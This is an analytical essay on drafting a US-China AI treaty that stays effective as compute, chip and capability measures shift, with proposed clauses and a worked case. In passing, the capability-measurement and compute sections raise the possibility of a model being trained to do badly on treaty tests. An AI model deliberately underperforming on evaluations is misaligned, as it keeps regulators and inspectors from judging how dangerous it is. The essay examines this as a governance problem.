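In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its base model, V3, and about 147,000 more to turn it into R1. That extra 5% raised the score on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, from 39% to 80%. A treaty inspector who looked only at total compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

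Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) further trained an open model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written out by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. It used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under a hundredth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Distillation needs a strong model to learn from and another to build on, so it mostly spreads existing capability, and it can do so across borders. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil.

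Developers can also use more computation when running a model, not just when training it. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on its test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The training compute was the same in both cases. A company with a large data centre could therefore recover some of the capability it lost to a cap on training compute.

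Teams of agents add to the problem because the cap applies to each model separately. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one Claude model directing several others did 90% better than a single model on its internal test of research tasks. The team used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. If every model in such a team had been trained below the cap, the team would comply, however capable it was.

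### Chips designed to fit the rule

American limits on chip exports to China show how quickly a manufacturer can adapt to a numerical threshold. The rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. In October 2022 the United States required a licence for chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data too slowly to need a licence.

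In October 2023 the United States dropped the test for links between chips from its export rule and added one for performance relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then offered the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the new rule's lowest tier for a chip of its kind began.

| Chip | Score | Speed of links | Licence under the 2022 rule? | Licence under the 2023 rule? |
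|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it could read from its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The metric regulators had chosen reflected a chip's suitability for training better than its suitability for running finished models, just as the latter was becoming more important. The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, but agreed to grant licences a few months later.

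Political decisions have since moved the line further than engineering did. Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, whose score is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of them. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its limits again, including for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A company that rents a chip abroad imports nothing, so the export rules had left a gap that had little to do with chip speed.

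An international treaty would face similar problems with any unit it chose. Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The limit would slow a secret run, but inspectors would still have to decide whether several sets of 16 in different buildings, connected over the internet, counted as a single set.

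### Measuring what a model can do

Capability is closer than compute to what governments care about, and measuring it would capture gains from better algorithms and reinforcement learning. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggest that the US government track capability with a single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They would include some private tests, because companies can train models on questions they have seen.

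A model's score on a private test still depends on the tools and computation the tester allows, as the o3 results showed. A developer could train a model to do badly on whatever a treaty measured, and examiners may have no test for a new and dangerous skill until after a model has it. No one can know a model's capabilities for certain until it has been trained, and by then another company or a spy may have copied it.

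A public dispute about one measure began on 30 November 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They adopted a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

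Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with 1 being a perfect score. Suppose a model gives the next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

The proposal is attractive because perplexity is easy to measure on text that no model has seen. Perplexity falls when developers find better algorithms, so a limit based on it would not loosen over time the way a compute cap does. Model scores can also be compared with human performance, because the mathematician Claude Shannon measured in 1951 how well people can guess the next letter in a text.

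Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has a stake in which measure the industry adopts. Still, the evidence supports his main objection. Reinforcement learning can double a model's score in mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at its perplexity limit would have a strong incentive to spend more on it.

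A developer could also easily game a perplexity limit by training a model to predict text slightly worse without harming the skills the developer wanted to keep. Perplexity therefore seems more useful as one of several measurements than as the limit itself. The exchange concerns voluntary limits among companies, but the same objections would apply if governments wrote perplexity into a treaty.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk directly, with outside assessors estimating the danger each company creates. Their example limit is a 1% existential risk per month, which would allow about 11% over a year. They admit that such judgements are subjective and so offer less protection against a malicious or incompetent government. Two rival governments would probably find it even harder to accept each other's estimates.

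### Types of product and stages of development

An agreement could instead name kinds of product, such as chatbots, agents and weapons. These categories overlap because one model can serve as all three. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it access to a browser and a bank account, without changing the underlying model. A treaty on chatbots would then not cover the agent, or the two governments would argue over how many tools make a chatbot an agent.

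Weapons are even harder to categorise. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it can cover a model used in an office but not the same model used in a command post. Under Bessent's account of Shenzhen, a government could call its targeting software an adviser because an officer approves each strike. If the officer has ten seconds to decide and no independent information, the label would be accurate but would protect very little. Defining systems by purpose would handle a model with many uses better than listing products would, but governments could still relabel the purpose, as Russia did with sprayed drugs.

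The line between training a model and using it is also blurry. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, and the chips do the same kind of work as when they answer customers. Distillation also begins with ordinary use of a larger model, whose outputs are then used to train a smaller one. Inspectors would therefore need to know how the outputs are used as well as what the chips are doing.

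The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation that developers use to generate artificial data and fine-tune a model, as well as the first large training run, but it refers to work "prior to deployment". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, although only the EU's courts can give a final interpretation. A company that kept training a model while customers used it could therefore still argue that the later computation does not count.

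Lifland and colleagues sort computation by who benefits from it. In one of their options, American companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The customers must be external because a company that could count its own staff as users might spend the 70% on running AI systems that do research. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. An auditor can check a date more easily than a capability, though companies would have a reason to dispute when training ended.

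### Why compute may still be the best first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but considered it the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They did not think compute alone should determine what developers must then do.

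Heim and Koessler have the better argument if compute is used only for sorting. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it but can test the model only after it exists. The count does not depend on the model's answers, so a model cannot lower it by performing badly. A rival government also has some chance of noticing a large undeclared run, because such runs need thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers and a great deal of electricity, whereas perplexity and test scores leave no such physical traces.

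The EU's law already works largely this way, since developers can contest the presumption that the threshold creates and the Commission can examine models below it. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar arrangement, in which lists determine where inspectors go and a broader definition determines what is forbidden. Under such an arrangement, an efficient model that fell below the threshold would escape automatic inspection but would not become lawful for that reason alone.

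Even a compute threshold used only as a filter eventually stops being useful. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the threshold must fall by about 65% a year to keep covering equally capable models. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little under four and a half years. A run of that size takes about 2,800 hours on a single H100, which would cost roughly $7,000 at $2.50 an hour. A university group can afford that, so inspectors would then have to sort through a very large number of harmless projects to find the few that mattered.

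## Drafting an AI agreement that survives a change of category

Any measure of AI that governments choose will probably stop tracking what they care about within a few years, but the drafters of an agreement can decide in advance what happens then. The earlier disputes suggest ten clauses that would help, though each has a drawback and it would be hard to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept several of them.

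### Published designs

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed design, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips, reviews training runs and decides which research is too dangerous. Finke focuses on how such a treaty should end, and assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a similar compute cap.

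*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes using compute only to decide which developers to scrutinize. Those above a threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways independent auditors could check. If they are right about the incentives, neither government has much reason to cheat openly. Clear categories would still matter, because without them each government could sincerely believe it was complying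 while the other saw a violation.

### What the agreement is for

An agreement could begin by stating its purpose:

> The purpose of this agreement is to prevent anyone from developing or operating AI that could cause a catastrophe. The parties shall read every term, number and list in light of that purpose.

The dispute over lasers and the ABM Treaty shows why such a clause might help, because the broad reading rested on single sentences. The Vienna Convention already requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose, but a clause like this one makes that purpose harder to dispute.

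A vague purpose can commit a government to more than it thought it had conceded, as Nicaragua found with "commerce". A precise purpose may exclude too much: the preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft refers to "the deaths of all people", which would be of little use to a government mainly worried about cyberattacks. Finke notes that signatories would need to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit, and the possible reasons range from rogue AI to unemployment.

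The second clause would define what the agreement restricts by its effects, and put technical details in a list underneath:

> "Restricted AI" means any AI, whatever its design or name, that could cause a catastrophe, alone or working with other systems. Annex A lists the models, methods and quantities that parties must declare and open to inspection. Leaving an item off Annex A does not make it lawful.

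The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, which is why Novichok agents were illegal weapons before anyone listed them. An AI agreement that defines its scope by what a model can do would be harder to get around by relabeling than one based on purpose, because a government can call a sprayed drug "law enforcement" but cannot change a model's capabilities by renaming it.

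The drawback of defining AI by its effects is that effects are hard to prove. Scher and colleagues' draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the draft therefore requires the parties to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove only that training exceeded a numerical limit. The presumption does not cover a dangerous system that stays within the limits, so an accuser would still have to prove that it meets the untestable definition.

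### Several triggers and a rule for overlaps

The third clause would use several proxies, any one of which creates a duty:

> A developer shall notify the commission if a model meets any of these conditions: (a) its training compute, summed over all runs, exceeds 10²² FLOP; (b) it matches a listed model on the commission's private tests; or (c) one operator runs copies of it on a shared task using more than 100 H100-equivalents. The compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to the total in (a).

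An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The clause responds to the American chip rules, which Nvidia twice satisfied by lowering whichever figure the rule measured. Scher and colleagues already use several measures to decide when a group of chips needs monitoring. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. A group needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in either processing capacity or memory.

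The memory test would cover a group of 14 Nvidia H20 chips. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them have 1,344 gigabytes, just over the limit of 1,280. Their combined processing score is 14 × 2,368 = 33,152, about 13% of the processing limit of 253,184.

The draft also prevents a developer from lowering its compute count by changing number formats. It counts either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10²⁴, even though it is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations.

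More triggers mean more false alarms. If each of the three triggers wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects, and the errors are independent, together they would flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³). A trigger should therefore create only a light duty, such as notification, and the ban should depend on something more certain.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a different proxy, the share of a company's computing power spent on making models more capable. A company would log every job on its chips, including models it runs for its own staff, and publish the totals. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They accept that a company could cheat a basic version of the log, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The scheme would detect a company's move from training to heavy internal use, which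 a cap on training would miss. But it also depends on classifying each job as capabilities research or something else, and a company would have most reason to choose a convenient label there.

The fourth clause would settle overlaps:

> If a system or activity fits more than one category, the strictest duty applies until the commission decides otherwise.

A tie-break is useful because it is quick, but the category it favors should depend on the agreement's purpose. The EU's customs rules instead decide by the order of a list. Without a tie-break, the party that chooses the label keeps the benefit while others argue. Kalshi did so for nineteen months.

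Scher and colleagues resolve one overlap in advance by counting any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as "post-training", which has a cap of 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main training cap. Without this definition, a developer could describe a long training run on an old model as training a new one and claim the higher cap. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making large changes.

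The strictest-duty rule will sometimes be too strict. A company that sold the same model for office work and for military planning would have to follow the military rules for both.

### Who may change a label or a number

The fifth clause would forbid relabelling, and would bind agencies and companies as well as the governments that signed:

> No party may treat a system or activity as outside this agreement because of its name, its owner, its location or the way its developer has divided the work. Each party shall bind its agencies and companies to this rule. Any party may challenge a classification before an independent panel.

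The tribal compacts had no such rule when Kalshi relabelled sports bets, and the missile export guidelines had none when the United States relabelled its drones.

Scher and colleagues' draft contains narrower versions of this clause. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to bring a group of them below the monitoring limit, or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring. When research involves more than one country, the draft holds each of them responsible, for example when a company in one country hires a person in another to operate chips in a third.

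Evasion is hard to distinguish from ordinary design. Nvidia made the H20 to fit the rule, but it was also a useful chip that customers wanted. A panel would be slow if it had to judge motives, but would punish companies for complying if it ignored them. Governments may also refuse to let outsiders judge what their security agencies do. Congress could still override the clause in US domestic law by passing a later law.

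The sixth clause would let a body update the numbers:

> The commission may change any number or list in the annexes by a two-thirds vote. A change binds every party after 60 days.

This follows the chemical weapons treaty, whereas the missile export guidelines can be changed only with every member's consent. Scher and colleagues' draft is much closer to the missile guidelines. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China each have a veto, so either could block approval and bring back the old threshold.

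They defend the vetoes on the grounds that no agreement is viable without both countries. This is probably right, since neither would let a majority of smaller states set limits on its leading companies. A two-thirds vote may therefore be out of reach at first. An alternative is a limit that changes automatically, such as a cap that halves every year unless the parties agree otherwise. A government that wanted to keep the old limit would need the other's consent. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out schedules worked similarly. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the cap would tighten needlessly. After seven halvings, a cap of 10²⁴ would be about 7.8 × 10²¹, below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring.

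An agreement also needs people to do the technical work. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the American nor the Chinese government has an institution with clear authority over evaluating frontier models. An American executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. China divides the work among many ministries and agencies. A commission created next year would therefore find few national experts who could speak for their governments.

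### What happens during a disagreement

The seventh clause would set the default while the parties argue:

> While the parties disagree about whether this agreement covers a system, its developer may continue to run it as it did on the day of the objection, but may not train it further, release it more widely or run more copies. The commission shall decide within 30 days. If it does not, these restrictions continue.

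The clause follows the ABM Treaty's strict default rather than New START's permissive one. But it lets a developer keep running its existing systems, because switching off a service that millions of people use is much more disruptive than delaying an upgrade.

Scher and colleagues' draft has two strict defaults. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any training run above 10²² FLOP, so a run cannot proceed if either side fails to respond. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is being used for something prohibited, the owner must switch the chips off. The article on disputes gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but it does not say what the accused government may do while the Executive Council considers the matter.

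A strict default invites abuse, since a company's rivals could persuade their government to object to every new product. The parties could limit the number of objections. Scher and colleagues similarly limit challenge inspections, the visits a party can request when it suspects cheating, to 20 a year in any one country.

The eighth clause would be a reopener:

> The parties shall meet within 30 days if a model below the compute cap matches one above it on the commission's tests, or if a state outside the agreement trains a model above the cap. If they reach no agreement within six months, the cap falls by half.

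The review clauses in the electronics agreement and New START set no consequence for failed talks. A useful reopener needs both an event that starts the talks and a consequence if they fail. Scher and colleagues rely on a conference every three years, though they accept that the interval may be too long. A fixed cap could be far out of date by the first conference. Their technical body could at least gather evidence sooner, by testing models trained within the limits to see whether the thresholds still made sense.

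Reopening any part of a treaty gives a dissatisfied government a chance to demand changes to the rest. If the cap is automatically halved when talks fail, the side that wants a lower cap also has a reason to let them fail. The parties could reduce both problems by limiting the talks to the annexes and letting the commission's technical staff propose the fallback number.

The ninth clause would give the losing side something to withhold:

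> If a new technology or interpretation deprives a party of a substantial part of what it bargained for, that party may suspend trade concessions of equal value until the parties restore the balance, whether or not anyone has broken this agreement. It may not suspend the limits on AI.

The Senecas had something valuable to withhold if the other side used a loophole, but Antigua had no comparable leverage. Trade concessions are better leverage than safety limits, because a government that responded to a loophole by lifting its own limits would add to the danger. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) recommends using trade pressure earlier, during negotiations. It argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The same pressure could help keep the deal in place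 if both sides had something to lose.

The hard part is deciding what counts as equal value. In Antigua's case, the two governments' estimates differed by a factor of several thousand. A lost safety benefit would be even harder to value.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a much stronger response. A government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, and the Executive Council would review the actions. The other parties promise not to treat them as aggression. This might deter a deliberate violation, but it is dangerous when two governments sincerely disagree about what a term covers. The draft would be safer if it ruled out force until an independent panel had settled any dispute about classification,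 though a government that feared extinction within days would not wait for its decision.

### Expiry and exit

The last clause would deal with how the agreement ends:

> This agreement lasts ten years. Within two years, the commission shall publish the conditions under which the parties will raise the compute cap. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, and its chips remain under inspection during that time.

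An agreement that expires can leave the parties with no agreement at all, as New START did. Finke adds two problems specific to AI. Developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend its final years preparing to scale up, and everyone who wants it to lapse would know when to lobby.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A fixed first period, then further phases | Unlimited |
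| Who decides when to relax the limits | A new body, set up at the start | The Executive Council, by consensus |
| Notice of withdrawal | 4 months | 12 months |
| Duties of a state that leaves | Not specified | Give up or disable its large groups of chips |

Finke's new body would spend the first period working out when developers could safely resume. It might ask experts whether the risk of catastrophe had fallen enough, or publish a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first. The list would be easier to verify, but would be another set of proxies. Companies could solve every listed problem on small models without showing that the solutions worked on large ones. Governments might also disagree with the experts about which risks matter, and Finke thinks a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom.

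The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to reach the cap. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave four months' notice could resume training in time to stay ahead. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in one earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

This calculation assumes a cap that takes a large data centre to reach, but Scher and colleagues' cap is much lower. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. An outsider with that many chips would need no construction, so four months would be far too slow for Finke's purpose. The draft's twelve months are instead meant to give inspectors time to remove or disable the leaving country's chips. The draft concedes that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea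 left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### One model, thirty updates and a thousand agents

Suppose a company trains a new model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, below the cap of 10²⁴. It then improves the model in thirty rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Finally, it uses 200 H100s to run a thousand copies that divide up tasks and check one another's work.

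Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the first run and confirm that it used only permitted techniques. Each later round falls below 10²² FLOP, so the company could run it without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could finish a round in six or seven days, and all thirty rounds in a little over six months.

The thirty rounds add up to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times the cap on post-training, and bring the model's total to 1.07 × 10²⁴, just above the main cap. But the draft applies its caps to each "training run" and does not say whether successive runs on one model count together. China could argue that the thirty rounds were a single process, and the company could answer that it released a new version after each round.

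The thousand agents would need a monitored facility, because their 200 chips are well above the limit of 16. If the company spread the chips over thirteen buildings, they would still count as one group because they would be working together. But the inspectors would be looking mainly for training, and running a model is allowed. The draft's list of methods for creating frontier models excludes those that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. Its commentary acknowledges that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. The research ban would apply if the agents were working on better training algorithms, but the training limits would not apply if they were planning a cyberattack.

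The ten clauses would deal with the case as follows.

| Clause | Thirty rounds of training | Thousand agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supports adding the rounds together | Supports treating the team as one system |
| Definition by effect | Catches the model if tests show it is dangerous | Catches the team if someone tests it as a team |
| Several triggers | Total passes the cap in round 23 | 200 chips is above the limit of 100, so the company must notify |
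| Strictest duty | No effect | Applies if the team counts both as ordinary use and as a new system |
| Ban on relabelling | Applies if the company split the work to avoid the cap | Applies if the company called the team separate products |
| Updates by vote | Affects later models | Affects later models |
| Default during disputes | Stops further rounds after an objection | Stops the company adding agents, but the thousand keep running |
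| Reopener | Starts talks if the model matches one above the cap | Starts talks only if the tests cover teams |
| Suspension | Compensates the other side | Compensates the other side |
| Expiry and exit | No effect | No effect |

Adding up the compute solves most of the training problem and takes only a small drafting change. Agents are harder to cover because the trigger depends on knowing whether the copies share a task. A thousand customers who each use one agent look much the same to an inspector as one customer who uses a thousand. The company's logs would show the difference, but the company might rent chips from several providers, none of which would see all the agents.

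None of the clauses would do much if the company published the model and strangers ran the agents. In that case, the clauses could control only the decision to publish, and perhaps the sale of large numbers of chips.

### Objections to flexible drafting

Broad definitions can prohibit far more than their drafters intended. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, the research ban covers only work that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and it exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. Article VIII on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, the book that inspired the proposal, also restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". That item does not require the work to be dangerous, so it could cover a student's project on logic-based AI. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say that it should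 not cover spellcheckers.

The drafters chose a broad definition because a treaty that covered only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop something else. A better compromise is to use the broad definition for what is forbidden, and to apply the duties to report and admit inspectors only to items on a short list. Most researchers would then never have to deal with the commission, although some would still avoid legitimate work because they could not tell what was forbidden.

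A second objection is that legislators cannot properly consent to numbers that a commission may change later. This objection is strongest against the amendment article in Scher and colleagues' draft, under which amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. The United States and China could therefore rewrite every other member's obligations. In the United States, the objection is also constitutional. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce later decisions of the Montreal Protocol's parties as American law, partly because doing so might give lawmaking power to an international body.

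The drafters could answer much of this by setting bounds. If the treaty allowed the commission to move the cap only between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, the Senate would know the strictest and loosest limits it was approving. Congress could also order an American agency to adopt changes within that range. But the bounds would also be fixed numbers, and if algorithms kept improving, the lower one would eventually be too high.

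Fixed lists are also easier to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over qualitative terms, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification can make countries more confident that others are keeping their commitments, which could widen the scope for cooperation between China and the United States. A clause that inspectors cannot check adds little to that confidence. This is a good reason to keep numbers in the agreement and judge routine compliance by them, but a weaker reason to leave out the broad definition, which would matter only when a developer had met every numerical limit and still built something dangerous.

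Finally, a government can use flexible terms to loosen an agreement as well as to tighten it. The United States relied on flexible wording to sell more drones. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the United States and China to both agree to any loosening, but it also lets the head of the technical body exempt activities "deemed safe" from the caps unless one of them objects. If both governments were under pressure from their companies, they might choose not to object.

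The agreement could let the commission tighten a limit by simple majority but require three-quarters to loosen one, and it could require the commission to publish its reasons for any exemption. However, a government might hesitate to join an agreement that could easily become stricter, and might leave sooner once it had. This makes the right to withdraw and the length of the notice period more important.

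*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would avoid these problems by keeping the dialogue between the two countries to a modest exchange of technical practices, instead of negotiating such an agreement. The exchange would cover matters such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability, and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. It would impose no obligations, so companies would have nothing to design around. It is also much more likely to happen soon, and the two governments could use it to develop shared tests and definitions. But it would not restrain a company that wanted to train a dangerous model, and by the time the governments wanted a binding limit, developers might need far less compute to reach the same level of danger.
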